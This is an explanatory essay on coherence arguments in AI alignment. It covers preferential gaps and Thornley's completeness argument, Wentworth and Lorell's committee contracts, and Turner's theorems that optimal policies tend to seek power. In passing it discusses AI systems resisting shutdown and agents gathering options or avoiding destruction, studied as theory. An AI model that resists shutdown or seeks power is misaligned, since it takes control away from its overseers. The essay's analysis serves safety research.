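In the comments on the AI Impacts post, Ngo replies that we don't know what it means for a real agent to have the inner preferences that Grace's argument requires. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something inside an agent might count as a preference if it tends to favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this again defines preferences by behaviour. He compares expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Health points are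 clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, answers that a theory of health points would greatly help a doctor decide whom to treat first. Ngo agrees, and likens this to how economics uses utilities. He objects to using the concept to work out how minds are built.

Shah and Grace nearly agreed by the end of their exchange. Grace distinguished between having goals weakly (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) and having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Coherence might lead from the first to the second. Shah accepted that this argument makes sense, but did not commit himself on how strong the effect is. He thought the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals at all, was weak.

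In one of Grace's illustrations, which is close to "always stay", two couples sit in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay where they are, so a test that looks only at behaviour must treat them alike, even though Grace expects the second car to drive off eventually. Such a test can show that no non-constant utility over places fits the parked cars, but it can't show which of them is under pressure to move.

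### Whether caring about outcomes is a premise or a result

Years after Shah's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it in a comment. Shah had linked to Yudkowsky's writings as the best explanation of the view he opposed. Yudkowsky considers someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and who will pay a penny for each trade to a preferred fruit. After three trades, this person has the same fruit as at the start and three cents less. One can always say that the person likes that sequence of trades. Yudkowsky replies that almost any training process that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalise strategies that go round in circles, and that evolution has done the same to animals. This is why most organisms behave in daily life as if they ranked the things they want.

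Another commenter replied that the argument needs two parts. Part 1 is that outcomes matter to the agent, for some reason that we have to supply. Part 2 is that if outcomes matter to a highly competent agent, it will do frightening things such as seizing resources. On this reading, Shah's point was only that nobody can leave out Part 1. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had given a perfectly good reason for Part 1, which is that developers train AI systems on tasks that reward results. But this is a prediction about developers, and the commenter didn't think it should be called a "coherence argument". A third participant thought the term covers a wide range of arguments, including this one.

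The same commenter illustrated why Part 1 matters with a class of teenagers who run a pretend stock market. None of them cares about finishing with the most pretend money, and they all try to push prices to numbers they find funny. Such a market would be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The third participant answered that these players would soon run out of money, and that players with more consistent strategies would then dominate trading.

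Suppose that, in the environment of A and B, a trainer scores only where the agent is, and gives A and B different scores. "Always move" is then not optimal, so training favours another policy, such as "go to A" if the trainer prefers A. In this case training produces coherence over states, as Yudkowsky argues. But if the trainer gives a point for each move, "always move" is the best policy and training preserves it. Whether training produces coherence over states therefore depends on what the trainer scores, as the other commenter argues.

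Training on outcomes also leaves open what the trained agent cares about. An agent that likes being at A and one that likes pressing its usual buttons behave alike until someone rewires the buttons. Developers who grade their systems on results in many different environments will tell the two apart more often, so success across those environments supports Part 1 better than success in a single one.

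### What a failing policy shows

If a policy maximises no non-constant utility over states, the agent may be indifferent between all the states, or it may care about its actions or its history. It may also be acting on false beliefs, or have nothing we would want to call a preference. Or it may have preferences between some pairs of states and lack them between others.

Wentworth described an agent of this last kind in *Why Subagents?* (2019). It prefers pepperoni pizza when it has pepperoni and mushroom when it has mushroom, so it never trades one for the other. Its policy is "always stay" with two states. Wentworth distinguishes this from indifference, since an indifferent agent would be willing to switch back and forth as long as switching cost nothing. He suggests thinking of the agent as a committee of two, one wanting pepperoni and the other mushroom, who must both agree to any change.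 The couple who can't agree on an outing are the same kind of committee.

With only two pizzas, the test does not distinguish indifference from indecision, because "always stay" fits a constant utility in both cases. A third option can reveal the difference, as in an example from *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it to the album. But they may still have no preference between the two, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and the completeness condition rules it out.

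We can put this person through the final-state test. Let them hold one item, receive one last offer of another, and keep what they have unless they strictly prefer the offer. The refusals and acceptances give these inequalities, among others:

- holding the egg and taking the egg with a dollar: u(egg + $1) ≥ u(egg);
- holding the egg and refusing the album: u(egg) ≥ u(album);
- holding the album and refusing the egg with a dollar: u(album) ≥ u(egg + $1).

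The three comparisons form a circle, so all three utilities are equal, and no non-constant utility over the items fits this behaviour. The person still has preferences over outcomes, since they take the extra dollar whenever it comes with what they already have, but a single utility function can't represent those preferences.

#### Thornley's argument about completeness

Thornley's larger claim in *There are no coherence theorems* is that people often misdescribe the theorems they cite as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be liable to choose a *dominated* strategy. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley finds that none of the cited theorems shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes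 that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Some arguments for completeness do mention losses, but Thornley thinks they fail. In the simplest, the person trades the egg for the album and then trades the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against their preferences, but they end up with something worse than they started with. Thornley answers that they can adopt a rule of never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they refuse the egg minus a dollar. He argues that if an agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this rule prevents every such loss and never requires the agent to choose against its preferences.

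This rule requires memory, because someone who holds the album and has never owned the egg may accept the egg minus a dollar, while someone who gave up the egg to get the album must refuse it. The rule is therefore not a policy over states if the states are just the items held. It becomes a policy over states if they also record every option the person has turned down, but then a utility over states can depend on these refusals too.

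Wentworth's simpler rule of trading only for something strictly better needs no memory and never leaves the agent worse off than when it started, but Thornley notes that it can miss a gain. If the agent can get the egg plus a dollar only by first trading its egg for the album, it keeps its plain egg.

Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends the completeness condition, objected to Thornley's rule in the comments. Once the person is holding the album, the original egg is gone and nothing still available is better than the egg minus a dollar, so the person has no reason to refuse it. Thornley replied that he was making a prediction about advanced artificial agents, not a claim about what rationality requires. For his purposes it is enough that such agents might follow the rule, and the rule has an obvious advantage. Gustafsson's objection has more force against someone who claims that incomplete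 preferences are rational.

Shah's reply was mostly about the word "theorem", and he proved a small one. It concerns an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds and cannot lose money through any cycle of switches. If the agent would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, then it would have to be paid to go from the third back to the first. So some theorems do derive something substantive from the absence of exploitation. Shah acknowledged that this one assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. He therefore agreed with Thornley that completeness needs an argument, and he regarded this as the same point he had made in 2018 about agents without preferences. He disagreed that earlier authors had made an error by leaving an assumption unstated when they described mathematics in English.

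Another commenter argued that we should expect gaps in an agent's preferences because comparing every pair of options takes time, and filling the gaps arbitrarily to save time may create cycles, which are worse.

#### Whether gaps close by themselves

Wentworth later changed his mind about his pizza agent. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, he credits Nate Soares with convincing him that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, because the committee's members can do better by making a contract. Wentworth and Lorell took up the question after Thornley proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. That proposal is less likely to work if agents tend to fill the gaps in their own preferences.

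Their example is a committee of two people with these utilities for three toppings:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they expect each of these two offers to come up half the time, with no further offers. With the vetoes, they end up with mushroom or anchovy equally often, for an average utility of 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If both agree in advance to give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni equally often, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John. Both gain because they get anchovy as often as before and pepperoni instead of mushroom.

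If one offer is more common than the other, the contract has to be randomised. For example, if the change from anchovy to pepperoni comes up twice as often, David gives up his veto with probability ½, and the amount of anchovy again stays the same. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is available whenever preferences are *strongly* incomplete, meaning that there are three options such that the agent prefers the second to the first but has no preference between the third and either of them. The egg, the egg with a dollar and the album are an example. If there are no three such options, they show that a utility function fits the preferences, provided we count the remaining gaps as indifference.

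By this definition, the two-pizza agent has only weakly incomplete preferences, and the utility that fits them is constant. *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that also ranks plain cheese below either topping alone, and both toppings above either alone. Its preferences are also only weakly incomplete, and a utility of 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni or mushroom alone, and 2 for both fits them.

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch. It assumes that the committee's members expect the same offers and can commit themselves before any arrive. The agent also has to contain something like members who can make contracts. A gap might instead come from a lack of information or time to think, in which case nobody inside the agent stands to gain from a deal. We might therefore expect a policy that fails because of a gap to change later, but only if we know something about how the agent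 works inside, which we can't learn from the test itself.

### Power-seeking and utilities over states

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alex Turner and others, contains theorems on the last step of the argument that Shah attacked, from maximising a utility to gathering resources and options. Roughly, they show that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions over states make it optimal to keep more options open. Here "most" means that for any reward function, at least half of the possible ways to reassign its values among the states produce a function that does this.

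Suppose an agent faces two doors and will press one more button after going through. The left door leads to a single room, and both buttons leave the agent there. Behind the right door, one button leads to a library and the other to a garden. Utility depends only on the final room. Three different utilities can be assigned to the three final rooms in six ways. The left room is best in two of these, so the agent should go left in those two and right in the other four. With ten buttons and ten final rooms behind the right door, the share of assignments that favour going right rises from 2/3 to 10/11.

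If the utility instead depends on the whole history, including which button the agent pressed, each door leads to two histories, one for each button. Across all the ways of assigning four different utilities to these four histories, the best history is on the left exactly half the time, so the preference for the right door disappears. It is also absent with ten buttons, or when every action in every state has an independently drawn reward. The right door was better for most utilities over states because a utility over states treats both buttons in the left room alike.

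A utility over histories doesn't always remove the effect. If going through the left door ends the run, so the agent presses no second button, the left door leads to one history and the right door to two. Going right is then again optimal for two thirds of the assignments. This case is more like an agent avoiding destruction than one preferring a large house to a small one. How far it applies depends on whether the utility can assign different values to different events after the agent is gone.

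Knowing that an agent maximises some non-constant utility over states isn't enough to apply the theorems. The agent that goes left does this too, since it maximises a utility that ranks the left room highest. To predict that an agent will go right, we need to think its utility is typical in the theorems' sense, and whether it is depends on how the agent got it. For example, a designer who trains a system to enter the left room and stay there hasn't drawn its utility at random.
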